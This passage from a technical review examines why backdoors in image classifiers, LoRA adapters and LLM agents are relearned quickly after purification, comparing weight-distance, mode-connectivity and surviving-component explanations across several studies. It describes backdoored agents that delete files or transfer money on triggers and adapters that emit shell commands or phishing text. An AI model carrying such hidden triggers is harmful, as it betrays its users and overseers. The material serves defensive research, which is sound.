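The clearest evidence of slow acquisition comes from models whose developers kept the material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one of them on ordinary data. For others, they filtered out documents related to biological threats, using a list of suspicious terms and, in one version, a classifier that reviewed some of the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Every model was trained on 550 billion tokens, and the filtering did not measurably harm unrelated abilities.

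O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. In earlier studies, attackers had consistently needed no more than several hundred steps to undo safeguards added after pretraining. The filtered models had to acquire the knowledge, whereas a model with an added safeguard may only have to start using it again.

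The filtered models are an imperfect baseline for unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered out too much data rather than too little, so these models probably also lack some harmless biology that would have made the hazardous facts easier to learn. A model that lacked only the hazardous facts might have learned them faster. A backdoor test avoids this problem if its clean baseline is the checkpoint the attacker started from.

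How much the model has to learn matters even more. Knowledge about biological threats consists of a great many facts, which a model learns slowly over 10,000 steps of training. A backdoor is a single association, which a clean model can learn from a handful of examples, as Fu and Gao's did. Filtering experiments can therefore show a gap of thousands of steps between a model that never knew something and one that only stopped using it, far more than a backdoor test is likely to show.

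## Distance from the backdoored weights as an explanation

A single poisoned image restored the Blended backdoor in purified classifiers, and Fu and Gao restored their backdoor in a language model with five examples and one epoch of training. Purification may leave the weights so close to the backdoored ones that a few training steps could lead back to them. Min and colleagues proposed this explanation for their image classifiers and then built a defence that tests it.

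### Paths through the loss landscape

The loss landscape is a map in which each point is a possible setting of a model's weights and the height of the ground is the model's error. Training moves the weights downhill. A basin is a low region with higher ground around it, and a barrier is high ground between two points. The height depends on the test examples, so the same weights can lie in a basin for ordinary images and on high ground for triggered ones.

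Even a small network such as ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so researchers look at thin slices of the loss landscape. In linear interpolation, they mix the weights of two models in varying proportions and measure the error of each mixture. Mixing two good networks often produces a bad one, which means there is a barrier of higher error between them. Two models have linear mode connectivity if the straight line between them crosses no barrier. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), generally found no barrier between two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, which suggests that pretraining leaves both in the same flat basin.

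Min and colleagues apply this to a backdoored model with weights $W_0$ and a purified model with weights $W_1$. (In the LoRA formula, $W_0$ stood for a frozen matrix. Here it stands for all the weights of the backdoored model.) They define the error path as

$$\mathcal{E}_t(W_0,W_1;D)=\mathcal{E}\big((1-t)W_0+tW_1;\,D\big),\qquad 0\le t\le 1,$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the error on a test set $D$. They use triggered images for $D$ and count an error whenever the model does not give the attacker's label, so this backdoor error equals 1 − ASR. At $t=0$ the mixture is the backdoored model, and at $t=1$ it is the purified one. A weight of 0.50 in the backdoored model and 0.10 in the purified one would be 0.42 at $t=0.2$ and 0.30 at $t=0.5$. Min and colleagues call the line the backdoor-connected path.

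### How far back the backdoor returns

Along this path from the purified model to the backdoored one, ASR for the ordinary defences has already passed 20% when $t$ is just under 0.5, where the mixture is only slightly more backdoored than purified. After exact purification, ASR is still at or below 2% at that point and stays low until $t$ is about 0.2, when more than 80% of the mixture comes from the backdoored model. These figures are averages over the attacks.

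Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary defences stop too early, at weights where the backdoor no longer works but that are still close to those of the backdoored model. Exact purification moves the weights farther away, so a retuning attack has to change them more to restore the backdoor.

However, $t$ is a proportion, not a distance. Let $d=\|W_1-W_0\|$ be the length of the path and $t_e$ the point where the backdoor starts working again, so that the purified model is $(1-t_e)d$ away from that point. With $t_e$ at roughly 0.5 for ordinary defences and 0.2 for exact purification, the distances are $0.5d$ and $0.8d$. If both paths were equally long, the exactly purified model would be 1.6 times as far from a working backdoor, but if its path were much shorter, it could be closer. A tester therefore needs the length of each path as well as the curve.

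BTI, the trigger-reconstruction method, also fits the pattern less clearly than the other defences. Min and colleagues write in one passage that its path curve is similar to that of exact purification, and in another that the two curves differ notably. If the curves are similar, BTI is a counterexample, because its backdoors returned after retuning.

### Separate basins that lie close together

Despite this closeness, Min and colleagues place the backdoored model in one basin and all the purified models in another, for two reasons. The backdoor error rises sharply on the path from the backdoored model to any purified one, which they call a barrier. The error stays high along the whole path from the exactly purified model to any other purified model, so the backdoor doesn't work anywhere on that path.

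A purified model can be in a different basin from the backdoored model and still be close to the boundary between them. Being in a different basin means only that the backdoor doesn't work there. The speed of relearning should depend on the distance to that boundary.

The word "barrier" can mislead here, because it suggests that the model's error must rise before it can return to the backdoored weights. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) uses two definitions that give opposite answers in this case. Under the first, a path has a barrier if the error at any point exceeds the straight line between the errors at its two ends. At $t=0.2$ that line is at about 20%, while the exactly purified mixture has a backdoor error of about 98%, so the barrier is about 78 points high. The second counts only error above that of the worse end. The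 purified end is already at about 98%, so there can be almost no barrier.

The landscape for triggered images is therefore more like a plateau that ends in a cliff. A purified model returning to the backdoored weights crosses the plateau and then drops. Min and colleagues found almost no rise in error on ordinary images along the same paths, so the benign examples in a retuning set should do little to keep the model from returning this way.

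The plateau may also be less flat than it looks, because backdoor error, like ASR, doesn't measure how much probability the model gives the attacker's label. Plotting the backdoor loss along the path would show whether the plateau already slopes towards the backdoored model.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues had earlier used paths between models as a defence in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020). They trained a path between two backdoored classifiers on a small amount of clean data. Models along the path had a low attack success rate and good accuracy on clean images, so models without a working backdoor can evidently lie between two that have one.

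### Path-Aware Minimization

If the distance along the path matters, increasing it should slow relearning. Min and colleagues tested this with a defence called Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), which imitates exact purification without the real trigger. It trains on clean images and on images that carry BTI's reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels. Each update has three steps:

1. Take the current weights $W$ and compute the direction back to the backdoored model, $W_d=W_0-W$.
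2. Move a distance $\rho$ in that direction, to a temporary model nearer the backdoored one.
3. Compute the gradient of the error at the temporary model, but apply it to $W$.

The objective is

$$\min_W\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(f\left(W+\rho\frac{W_d}{\|W_d\|_2};\,x\right),\,y\right)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification error and $\rho$ is the step size. The detour matters because ordinary training stops learning from the reconstructed trigger once the model answers correctly, as there is then almost no error to correct. At the temporary model the backdoor still partly works, so training continues to correct it. If training succeeds, the model resists the reconstructed trigger at $W$ and also at a distance $\rho$ towards the backdoored weights, which gives it a safety margin in that direction.

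After retuning, PAM's ASR was far below that of the five ordinary defences, which was at least 54.93% in the main CIFAR-10 setting. The table gives averages over the attacks, and all columns except the first show ASR after retuning.

| Setting (share of images poisoned) | PAM before retuning | PAM | Exact purification | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (5%) | 2.24% | 4.55% | 2.22% | 2.73% |
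| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (10%) | 1.41% | 3.73% | 3.02% | 2.73% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 (5%) | 1.23% | 4.97% | 3.25% | 3.79% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 (5%) | 1.43% | 4.52% | 2.18% | 3.12% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 (5%) | 0.21% | 0.95% | 0.50% | 0.85% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 (5%) | 1.56% | 7.48% | 0.88% | 1.36% |

Min and colleagues write that the average stays below 4.5% on all three datasets, which the Tiny-ImageNet figure contradicts. Some individual attacks did worse than the average. The SSBA backdoor, for example, returned to 14.26% on Tiny-ImageNet and 14.23% on ResNet-50, compared with 2.72% and 3.03% for the clean models. So PAM removes most, but not all, of the relearning gap in these experiments.

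Better evidence comes from varying the step size. For the Blended attack on ResNet-18, a larger step gave a model that relearned less:

| Step size $\rho$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR before retuning | 6.33% | 2.07% | 1.67% | 0.50% | 1.00% |
| ASR after retuning | 33.29% | 10.06% | 2.69% | 2.62% | 0.30% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 94.03% | 93.64% | 93.34% | 92.12% | 91.99% |

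Min and colleagues also combined BTI with sharpness-aware minimization, which takes a similar detour but moves in the direction that raises the error most. Models purified this way relearned all four backdoors, with ASR between 92.01% and 100% after retuning, so the direction of the detour seems to matter. The comparison is weakest for Blended, where ASR was still 42.49% before retuning.

On CIFAR-10 they set $\rho$ to 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and 0.9 for BadNet and LC, and they used 0.4 on the other two datasets. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose $\rho$ this way. They suggest choosing $\rho$ so that accuracy on ordinary images stays above a minimum such as 92%, which requires no knowledge of the trigger. For Blended, that rule would allow a $\rho$ of 0.7, with nearly the same result as the 0.5 they used. But the minimum has to suit the model, since the backdoored DenseNet-161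 models started at only about 90% accuracy.

Moving the weights further from the backdoored model also lowers accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, PAM reduced it from 73.10% to 68.23%, about twice the loss from exact purification. A simplified mathematical model in *UnlearningSoup* (2026), a study of unlearning in language models, has the same trade-off. As the weights move along the line from the original model through an unlearned one, the final evaluation error falls, then rises if they go too far, although the training error may keep falling.

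### Does the distance cause the slow relearning?

The tester chooses the straight line. Retuning starts at $W_1$ and follows whatever path lowers the error on the retuning set, and that path may curve or end at a backdoored model quite unlike $W_0$. A clean model can learn the backdoor even though it has no backdoored weights to return to. *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) makes a related point, that interpolation loses information by looking at only one dimension, though it represents that line exactly.

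The direction of travel could be measured. Let $W_{ra}$ be the weights after retuning. The cosine

$$\cos\varphi=\frac{(W_{ra}-W_1)\cdot(W_0-W_1)}{\|W_{ra}-W_1\|\,\|W_0-W_1\|}$$

is 1 if retuning heads straight back to the backdoored model and near 0 if it goes somewhere unrelated. With 11 million weights, two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.0003, so even 0.1 would be informative. A clean model with the same retuning would provide a baseline, because any two models that learn the same trigger might move in partly similar directions. Min and colleagues report ASR along the path but no measurement of this kind.

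The paper's other evidence that distance explains relearning is a correlation across six purified models and the PAM intervention. The correlation depends heavily on the model produced by exact purification, the only one of the six that relearned slowly. That model differs from the others in more than distance, because it was trained on the same trigger that the retuning attack uses.

PAM is stronger evidence because Min and colleagues designed it to change the distance. But PAM corrects the model at points where the backdoor is partly active, which may also remove more of the backdoor's internal mechanism than ordinary training does. The greater distance could then be a by-product of that removal and not the reason relearning slows. An experiment could separate the two by pushing the weights away from $W_0$ in a direction that leaves the mechanism intact and testing whether relearning still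 slows.

### Weight distance and unlearning

Research on unlearning offers a partial check. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (*From Dormant to Deleted*, NeurIPS 2025) made image classifiers forget chosen training images. After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten images was around 50%. Fine-tuning on only the remaining images raised it to nearly 100% for many unlearning methods, while a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at 50%. The effect was clear for atypical images, which a model can't easily classify if it hasn't seen them.

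They found that the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights and the linear mode connectivity between the two models both predicted resistance to relearning. When they added a training term that pushed the weights away from the original, the models resisted relearning much better than those unlearned with earlier methods. This agrees with Min and colleagues on another task, though again only for small image classifiers.

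Cheng and Amiri interpolated between original and unlearned language models on MUSE, a benchmark on which models must forget news articles or books. Along most of the path, a model could behave much like the original, and strong forgetting appeared only after the weights had moved past some threshold. Verbatim recall of the forgotten text faded before knowledge of its content. The curves for ordinary purified classifiers are similar, with the old behaviour returning well before the mixture reaches the original model.

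They also made a model more resistant to relearning by averaging several unlearned models along a path between two of them. They attribute the improvement to a smoother loss landscape rather than greater distance. An average can't be farther from the original weights than the farthest model that went into it, so this method, at least, does not rely on moving the model farther from those weights.

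Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, tested distance directly as a predictor in language models. (They are a different group from the developers of Lethe.) They unlearned facts about invented authors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on forgotten data, other data or both. They measured relearning by the rise in extraction strength, a score for how readily the model reproduces the forgotten text. These are averages over the three kinds of fine-tuning for the smaller model:

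| Unlearning method | Distance moved | Rise in extraction strength |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.569 | 0.198 |
| NPO (trains the model away from the forgotten answers) | 0.748 | 0.122 |
| RMU | 0.769 | 0.420 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.079 |
| Chen and colleagues' own pruning method | 81.4 | 0.058 |

NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far, but the RMU model relearned more than three times as much. The two pruning methods moved the weights over a hundred times as far because they set many weights to zero. Of the two, the method that moved the weights less was more robust.

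Chen and colleagues then computed a rank correlation between distance and relearning over 30 unlearned models, where −1 would mean that models that moved farther always relearned less. They excluded models that unlearning had ruined, since random damage can also move weights a long way. The correlation was −0.36, but only −0.10 when they left out models unlearned with their own method. For the 3-billion-parameter models, also leaving out their own method, it was +0.13.

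A score for which weights had moved did much better. For each weight, they estimated its importance for the forgotten data, $\mathcal{F}$, and for the data to be kept, $\mathcal{R}$. They then compared both with the squared changes $D=(\Delta W)^2$:

$$\mathrm{FRAG}=\cos(\mathcal{F},D)-\cos(\mathcal{R},D).$$

The score is high when unlearning changed the weights that matter for the forgotten data and left the others alone. Its correlation with relearning was −0.78, or −0.74 when the paper's own method is excluded. It mainly separates pruning from methods that change all the weights a little, and it ranks those methods only coarsely.

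This score predicts relearning partly because of how fine-tuning works. In a linear layer $y=Wx$, the gradient for a weight is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_i}\,x_j,$$

so training can't change a weight whose input $x_j$ is zero on the training data. If unlearning edits weights that only the forgotten text activates, further training on other text leaves those edits in place. A retuning attack gives the attacker more, because its poisoned examples contain the trigger and activate the same inputs as the backdoor. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their argument weakens when the attacker has the forgotten data, but the −0.78 comes from that kind of attack.

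*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) likewise attributes the weakness to the direction of the change, arguing theoretically that unlearning mostly changes a model in the directions an attacker can most easily reverse.

### Tracing the path in a language model

There seems to be no interpolation study of a backdoored language model yet, but Fu and Gao's repeated projections come close to a distance experiment. Each projection removes a part of $B$ that is perpendicular to what remains, so by Pythagoras a 19% reduction in the norm of $B$ means that the removed part was about 59% as long as the original $B$. After six rounds the norm had fallen by 67%, so the total removed part was about 94% as long. The first-epoch ASR fell from 100% to 0% over the same six rounds. But moving a LoRA adapter away from the backdoored weights in this way also moves it towards the clean base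 model, so the experiment can't show which of the two slows relearning.

The path itself would be easy to trace for their one-direction projection. Write $W_{\text{base}}$ for a frozen matrix of the base model. The backdoored layer uses $W_{\text{base}}+\beta BA$, the purified layer uses $W_{\text{base}}+\beta(I-u_1u_1^\top)BA$, and the mixture of the two is

$$W_{\text{base}}+\beta\,(I-t\,u_1u_1^\top)BA.$$

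Moving back from $t=1$ to $t=0$ therefore gradually restores the deleted direction from zero to full strength. Testing this explanation would only require measuring ASR and the backdoor loss at a series of values of $t$, with no training. If the backdoor returned only near $t=0$ and the model still relearned it in one epoch, distance along the path would be a poor explanation for that model's fast relearning.

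## Surviving parts of the backdoor as an explanation

A backdoored model needs a part that detects the trigger and a part that produces the payload. If either part fails, the attack success rate falls to zero. A defence that disables one part can therefore look as if it had removed both, and a retuning attack then only has to rebuild the missing part. Under this explanation, the speed of relearning depends on which parts still work after purification, whereas under the distance explanation it depends on how far purification moved the weights.

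### A backdoor made of two numbers

The following model is an invented illustration with no data behind it. Suppose the whole backdoor consists of $a$, the strength of the detector, and $b$, the strength of the output part. On a triggered input the model's output is $ab$, where 1 stands for the full payload and 0 for none. The backdoored model has $a=b=1$. A retuning attack lowers the loss

$$L=\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$$

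by gradient descent. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=-(1-ab)\,b,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=-(1-ab)\,a.$$

With a step size of 0.1, each step adds $0.1(1-ab)\,b$ to $a$ and $0.1(1-ab)\,a$ to $b$. The gradient on $b$ is proportional to $a$, because $b$ affects the output only through the product $ab$. The output part $b$ is therefore quick to learn when the detector $a$ is strong.

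Suppose a defence erases the output part and leaves the detector intact, so that $a=1$ and $b=0$. The output is then zero, but the first retuning step adds 0.1 to $b$. Over six steps the output rises to 0.10, 0.19, 0.28, 0.36, 0.44 and 0.51, passing one half at the last step.

A nearly blank model, with $a=b=0.1$, starts with almost the same error. But the gradient on $b$ is $0.99\times0.1=0.099$ instead of 1, and both numbers grow by only about 10% per step at first. The output is 0.03 after six steps and 0.09 after 12, and it passes 0.5 at step 24.

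The table adds some other starting points. The last column gives the straight-line distance from the backdoored model at $a=b=1$.

| Starting point | $a$ | $b$ | Steps until $ab$ passes 0.5 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output part erased | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Detector erased | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Both weakened equally | 0.29 | 0.29 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Output part erased, detector halved | 0.5 | 0 | 14 | 1.12 |
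| Both weakened until $ab=0.05$ | 0.22 | 0.22 | 15 | 1.10 |
| Nearly blank | 0.1 | 0.1 | 24 | 1.27 |
| Even closer to blank | 0.01 | 0.01 | 48 | 1.40 |

The row with $ab=0.05$ simulates exact purification. Training the backdoored model towards an output of zero on triggered inputs shrinks $a$ and $b$ equally, because they start equal and have the same gradient. Erasing $b$ alone gives a lower output, 0 instead of 0.05, but the backdoor then returns in 6 steps instead of 15, so a model with a lower ASR can relearn the backdoor faster.

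These figures can't be used to predict how real models behave. The count of 24 steps depends on the arbitrary choice of 0.1, and a model with both numbers at exactly zero would never learn, because both gradients would be zero. A clean language model can also already read the characters of a trigger and write a shell command, so it may mostly lack the connection between them.

### The same gradient in a LoRA adapter

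In a LoRA adapter, $A$ reads a layer's input and $B$ writes the correction to its output, so $A$ resembles the detector and $B$ the output part. Suppose a defender replaces $B$ by a projected version $B'$ and leaves $A$ alone. Let $z$ be the layer's input on a triggered prompt and $g$ the gradient of the poison loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for $B'$ is then

$$\nabla_{B'}L=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[g\,(Az)^\top\big].$$

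Here $Az$ corresponds to $a$ in the two-number model. If $A$ still responds to the trigger, the first training step can begin to restore the direction that the defender deleted.

Fu and Gao measured this gradient for their one-direction projection. In all 168 matrices it had a nonzero component along the deleted direction, which held 3.47% of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared entries) on average. They report that this is 31 times the 0.11% a random direction would hold in a matrix with 896 output dimensions. But two of the seven matrices in each layer of this model have only 128 output dimensions, where a random direction would hold 0.78%, and two have 4,864. Averaged over all the matrices, a random direction would hold about 0.28%, so the measured share is about 12 times chance. This still suggests that training tends to repair the deleted direction, though a benign adapter would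 have been a better comparison than a random direction.

This argument applies only when someone keeps training the same adapter. Fu and Gao merge the adapter before retuning, so $A$ alone gives no head start in their test. When they combined the poisoned $A$ with output directions from a benign adapter, the first-epoch loss was 2.210, close to the clean model's 2.270. The purified adapter's head start must therefore come from what remains of the product $BA$.

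### How much of the trigger's effect a projection misses

To measure what remains, Fu and Gao use the same differences in output from which they take the direction to delete. For an instruction $x$ and a suffix $t$, the difference is

$$\delta(x,t)=BA\,\big[z(x\oplus t)-z(x)\big].$$

They subtract the average of the 72 differences for each matrix and split the rest, by singular value decomposition, into at most eight perpendicular directions with strengths $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_8$. The trigger energy is the sum of the squared strengths. Projecting out the strongest direction removes $\sigma_1^2$ and misses the rest, so the share missed is

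$$\frac{\sigma_2^2+\dots+\sigma_8^2}{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_8^2}.$$

The paper gives 58.30% as the share that survives the one-direction projection, but calls it a share of the energy in some places and of the norm in others. The norm is the square root of the energy, so if 58.30% is a share of the norm, the surviving energy is about 34%. The paper also states that the projection removes 34.58% of the trigger energy, which fits neither reading. That figure almost exactly matches the fall in the squared norm of $B$, so it probably describes the weights rather than the trigger.

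In a second adapter, trained on three triggers, the strongest direction held an average of 58% of a matrix's energy, leaving 42% in other directions. When Fu and Gao gave more weight to matrices with more energy, the strongest direction held 73%, leaving 27%. The exact share is therefore unclear, but by every estimate at least a quarter of the trigger's effect on the adapter's output survives a projection that brings ASR to zero.

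Trigger energy isn't specific to the trigger, either, because the procedure also finds a strongest direction in a harmless adapter. Fu and Gao trained a benign adapter to give short answers, and when they projected this direction out of it, the average answer grew from 56 to 119 characters. Some of the surviving energy may therefore come from ordinary skills.

Fu and Gao also trained one adapter to respond to a code comment with a shell command and to the word "hello" with a Chinese phishing message. The strongest direction still held 81% of the energy, and the next held 10%. Removing the strongest direction stopped both payloads. They interpret this direction as a switch from normal answering to a fixed template, whatever the template contains. If so, the projection breaks the switch between detector and payload, and the knowledge of each payload may survive elsewhere in the adapter.

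The position of these parts in the network is consistent with this explanation. Fu and Gao projected the strongest direction out of only some of the 24 layers of their smallest model. ASR was 60.4% before purification, 68.8% after they edited only the first eight layers, 54.2% after the middle eight and 0% after the last eight. The last third of the network evidently matters most for producing the payload. Editing only the last eight layers leaves whatever the first 16 contribute untouched, so this account predicts that such a model would relearn very quickly, but Fu and Gao did not retune it.

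### Three effects on the speed of relearning

Fu and Gao divide their relearning results into what they call three tiers, which correspond to three separate influences on the reactivation curves.

The attack success rate (ASR) after one epoch tracks how much trigger energy survives purification. As more directions were projected out over six rounds, the reported share of surviving energy fell from 58.3% to 36.6%, 28.4%, 22.7%, 16.9% and finally 12.4%, while first-epoch ASR fell from 100% to zero. The reported threshold is near 20% surviving energy. The rank correlation between surviving energy and first-epoch ASR is 0.986, but the weight norm also fell in every round, and any quantity that did so would show the same correlation.

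They therefore varied the norm separately. Permuting or rotating the columns of the poisoned $B$ kept the norm of the adapter's weight change at 4.38, larger than the purified adapter's 3.46, but broke the match between $B$ and $A$. After one epoch of retuning, ASR was 0% and the losses were 2.255 and 2.369, about the same as the clean model's. They also added random noise to the poisoned adapter until its norm was 10.09, and after one epoch ASR was 100% and the loss was below 0.08. The size of the weight change therefore doesn't determine how fast the backdoor is relearned, though the noisy adapters were never purified and their backdoors presumably still worked before the retuning.

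The ASR after two epochs reflects how fast the clean base model learns the backdoor, and removing parts of an adapter can at best slow relearning to that speed.

Slower relearning than this requires benign training, and the benefit depends on the direction in which that training moves the weights. Fu and Gao randomly rotated the output directions of their benign adapter, which preserved its norm and singular values. With the rotated adapter, ASR after the second epoch was 100% instead of 41.7%, and the first-epoch loss was 2.309 instead of 3.020. They attribute this to the benign adapter happening to push the model away from the payload, which raises the poison loss, whereas a randomly rotated adapter on average doesn't. These results come from a single retuning run and 12 prompts.

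### Projecting both factors

Projecting $A$ as well as $B$ should matter most when training continues on the same adapter. If $A$ no longer responds to the trigger, the gradient that would repair $B$ shrinks, just as the gradient on $b$ does when $a$ is small. After merging, only the product of $A$ and $B$ affects the model, so projecting $A$ removes little more once the output directions are gone from $B$.

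Fu and Gao's results for repeated projection agree with this. First-epoch ASR was 16.7% after five rounds on $B$ alone and 8.3% after five rounds on both matrices, a difference of one prompt out of 12. The losses were 1.763 and 1.770.

The weight norms may explain why projecting both matrices once gave a first-epoch ASR of 100% in one test and 48.7% in another. The model with 100% has a norm of 3.455, the same as after projecting $B$ alone, while the model with 48.7% has a norm of 2.841. The 100% may therefore come from a model in which only $B$ had changed. If so, projecting both matrices once does help.

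They did not compare the two projections when training continues on the same adapter, which is where this account predicts the largest difference.

Projection also has difficulty removing a backdoor that shares directions with the useful skill. Fu and Gao measured the squared cosine between the strongest trigger direction and the strongest direction on clean inputs. It averaged 0.547 over the matrices, compared with about 0.125 for two random directions in an eight-dimensional space. Because NEEDLE protects the clean direction, it has to leave about 55% of the energy along the main trigger direction. That would explain why the backdoor sometimes still worked after their version of NEEDLE, before any retuning.

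### Hijacked directions and the retention ratio

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* offers another way to measure what survives. Yang and colleagues measured the angles between the five strongest directions of weight change in a backdoored projector and those in one trained only on clean data. In all six attacks, most directions lay within 30° of a benign counterpart, and one lay more than 70° away. They call such a direction hijacked, because the backdoor appears to take over a direction that ordinary training would have used. The overall strength of the weight changes was nearly identical in the two projectors.

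Let $\Delta W_l$ be the change that backdoor training made to matrix $l$, $\Delta W'_l$ the change that remains after a defence, and $D_l$ a matrix whose columns are the hijacked directions. The hijacked-energy retention ratio is

$$r=\frac{\sum_l\|\Delta W'_l D_l\|_F^2}{\sum_l\|\Delta W_l D_l\|_F^2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. (The paper transposes the weight changes in this ratio, but its projection formula requires the form above.) A ratio of 1 means that the defence left all of this energy in place, 0 means that it removed all of it, and a value above 1 means that it strengthened the hijacked directions.

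The ratio was at least 0.93 for the four earlier defences (clean fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, ANP and CLP) and at most 0.17 for OrthoPurify. OrthoPurify's ratio isn't zero, probably because the defender has to estimate the hijacked directions from a few steps of clean training, and the estimate is slightly off.

Fine-Pruning almost completely suppressed the BadNet attack but left at least 93% of the hijacked energy in place, and the backdoor soon returned during re-poisoning. OrthoPurify left far less of this energy, and the ASR rose more slowly afterwards. Surviving parts of the backdoor would produce this pattern, but the test had no clean baseline.

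The ratio is still only indirect evidence. OrthoPurify removes these directions, so a low ratio for it was almost guaranteed. No defence had a ratio between 0.17 and 0.93, so we cannot tell whether relearning slows gradually as the ratio falls. A defence could also block the backdoor by changing other weights, and the ratio would not reflect this.

Yang and colleagues also kept only the hijacked directions and discarded the rest of the weight change. The attack then rarely worked, so the backdoor depends on directions that the projector learned for its normal task too. OrthoPurify leaves those in place. How much they help the attacker may depend on the clean baseline. They should give little advantage over a projector trained on clean data, which would also contain them, but they might give an advantage over the original, untrained projector.

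### Recognising the trigger without carrying out the payload

Experiments on agents, language models that act by calling software tools, most clearly separate recognizing a trigger from carrying out the harmful action. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to carry out a harmful action when a trigger appeared. The triggers included a city, a range of internet addresses and a language, and the actions included deleting files and transferring money. The training examples also taught the agent to announce each trigger in a set phrase, such as "Magic location detected!" The recognition rate measures how often the agent says the phrase, and the ASR measures how often it carries out the action.

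As in the defence by Lin and colleagues, the defender plants a known backdoor, B, on top of the unknown original, A, and then trains the model to behave well when B's trigger appears. Huang and colleagues tried training the model either to simply complete the user's task or to acknowledge the trigger, refuse the harmful action and carry on. The second version stopped B's action almost completely, although all three models they tested still recognised B's trigger 100% of the time.

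This shows that the two parts can separate, but not that defences usually separate them. The acknowledging version trains the model to announce the trigger, so the high recognition rate is the intended result. B is also the defender's own backdoor, not the hidden one.

A better test is what happened to A when the defender had only installed B. In 100 experiments where B took hold, A disappeared in 56, persisted in 15 and partly survived in 10. In the other 19, the model still produced the phrase announcing A's trigger at least half the time but carried out A's action in at most 5% of cases. In ten of these, A and B had the same type of trigger and therefore the same phrase, so training on B could have preserved it. In the other nine, only A used the phrase, so training on B can't have taught it. At least in these nine, the detector seems to have survived the loss of the payload.

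Sometimes A's trigger began to set off B's action, which Huang and colleagues call rerouting. This happened at least half the time in eight of the 19 models, and in six of those eight the two triggers were of the same type. A's detector may have become connected to B's action. Alternatively, training on, say, Arabic requests may have taught the model to react to any foreign language, in which case A's detector played no part. Installing B on a model that never had A would distinguish between these explanations.

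They also examined the model's internal activations with the J-lens, a method that estimates which words each layer makes the model more likely to say. After the defence, the original trigger produced a harmless answer, but words related to the trigger were still among the ten strongest candidates in some layers. These words may come from a surviving detector, but their presence doesn't show that the model detected the trigger, because such words were also prominent in the backdoored model on an input without the trigger, until the final layer. The evidence from the defended model is also only one example.

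None of these experiments measured relearning, but if this account is right, a model that still announces B's trigger should relearn B's action faster than one that learned to ignore it, even though both have an ASR near zero.

### Parts that several backdoors share

If backdoors share parts, a defence aimed at one may disable another. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. Each backdoor had a trigger of three unusual words and a payload such as switching to French, writing in capitals or printing a fixed sentence. They then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the German backdoor's trigger also suppressed the French backdoor. A control model trained on clean text kept its backdoors.

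To explain this, they compared the changes inside the model. Let $\bar d_{i}(D_b)$ be a list of numbers, one for each attention head and feedforward block, that records how much removing backdoor $i$ changed that component's activations on prompts with trigger $b$. The distance between removing $b'$ and removing $b$ itself is

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{b',b}=\big\|\bar d_{b'}(D_b)-\bar d_b(D_b)\big\|_1,$$

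the sum of the absolute differences. When this distance was small, the untargeted backdoor usually stopped working. The average rank correlation between the distance and the remaining ASR was 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Part of this correlation may be unavoidable, since a model that no longer gives the payload will tend to have activations like those of a directly purified model. The triggers also all have the same form, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply have learned to ignore strings of three odd words. In that case the backdoors would share a detector, but a backdoor with a different kind of trigger might not share it.

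The output part of a backdoor may belong to the model's ordinary abilities. According to Bouger and colleagues, earlier work by Lasnier and colleagues on French and German triggers found that the attention heads the trigger activates largely overlap with those that normally encode the output language. No defender would want to remove a model's ability to write French, so the output part of such a backdoor survives every reasonable defence. Because the clean model has this part too, a relearning gap would have to come from a surviving detector or from the connection between the detector and the output.

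### Where the two explanations differ

The distance account and the surviving-parts account predict the same results in most of the existing experiments. A small purifying edit keeps the weights close to the backdoored ones and leaves most parts of the backdoor in place. Exact purification moves the weights further away and, at least in the two-number model, weakens both parts.

In the two-number model, erasing the output part and weakening both parts equally can each leave the model exactly 1 away from the backdoored point, but relearning takes 6 steps in one case and 12 in the other. Distance tracks relearning speed only roughly because it doesn't reflect which of the numbers changed.

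Fu and Gao's noisy adapters are a step towards such a test. Random noise is nearly perpendicular to the existing weight change, so by Pythagoras it moved the adapter about 9.1 from the backdoored weights, more than twice the base model's distance of 4.4. But the payload was back, or still there, after one epoch. This is evidence against distance alone being a sufficient explanation. Distance to the point where the backdoor starts working could still be what matters, since the noise may never have moved the adapter past that point.

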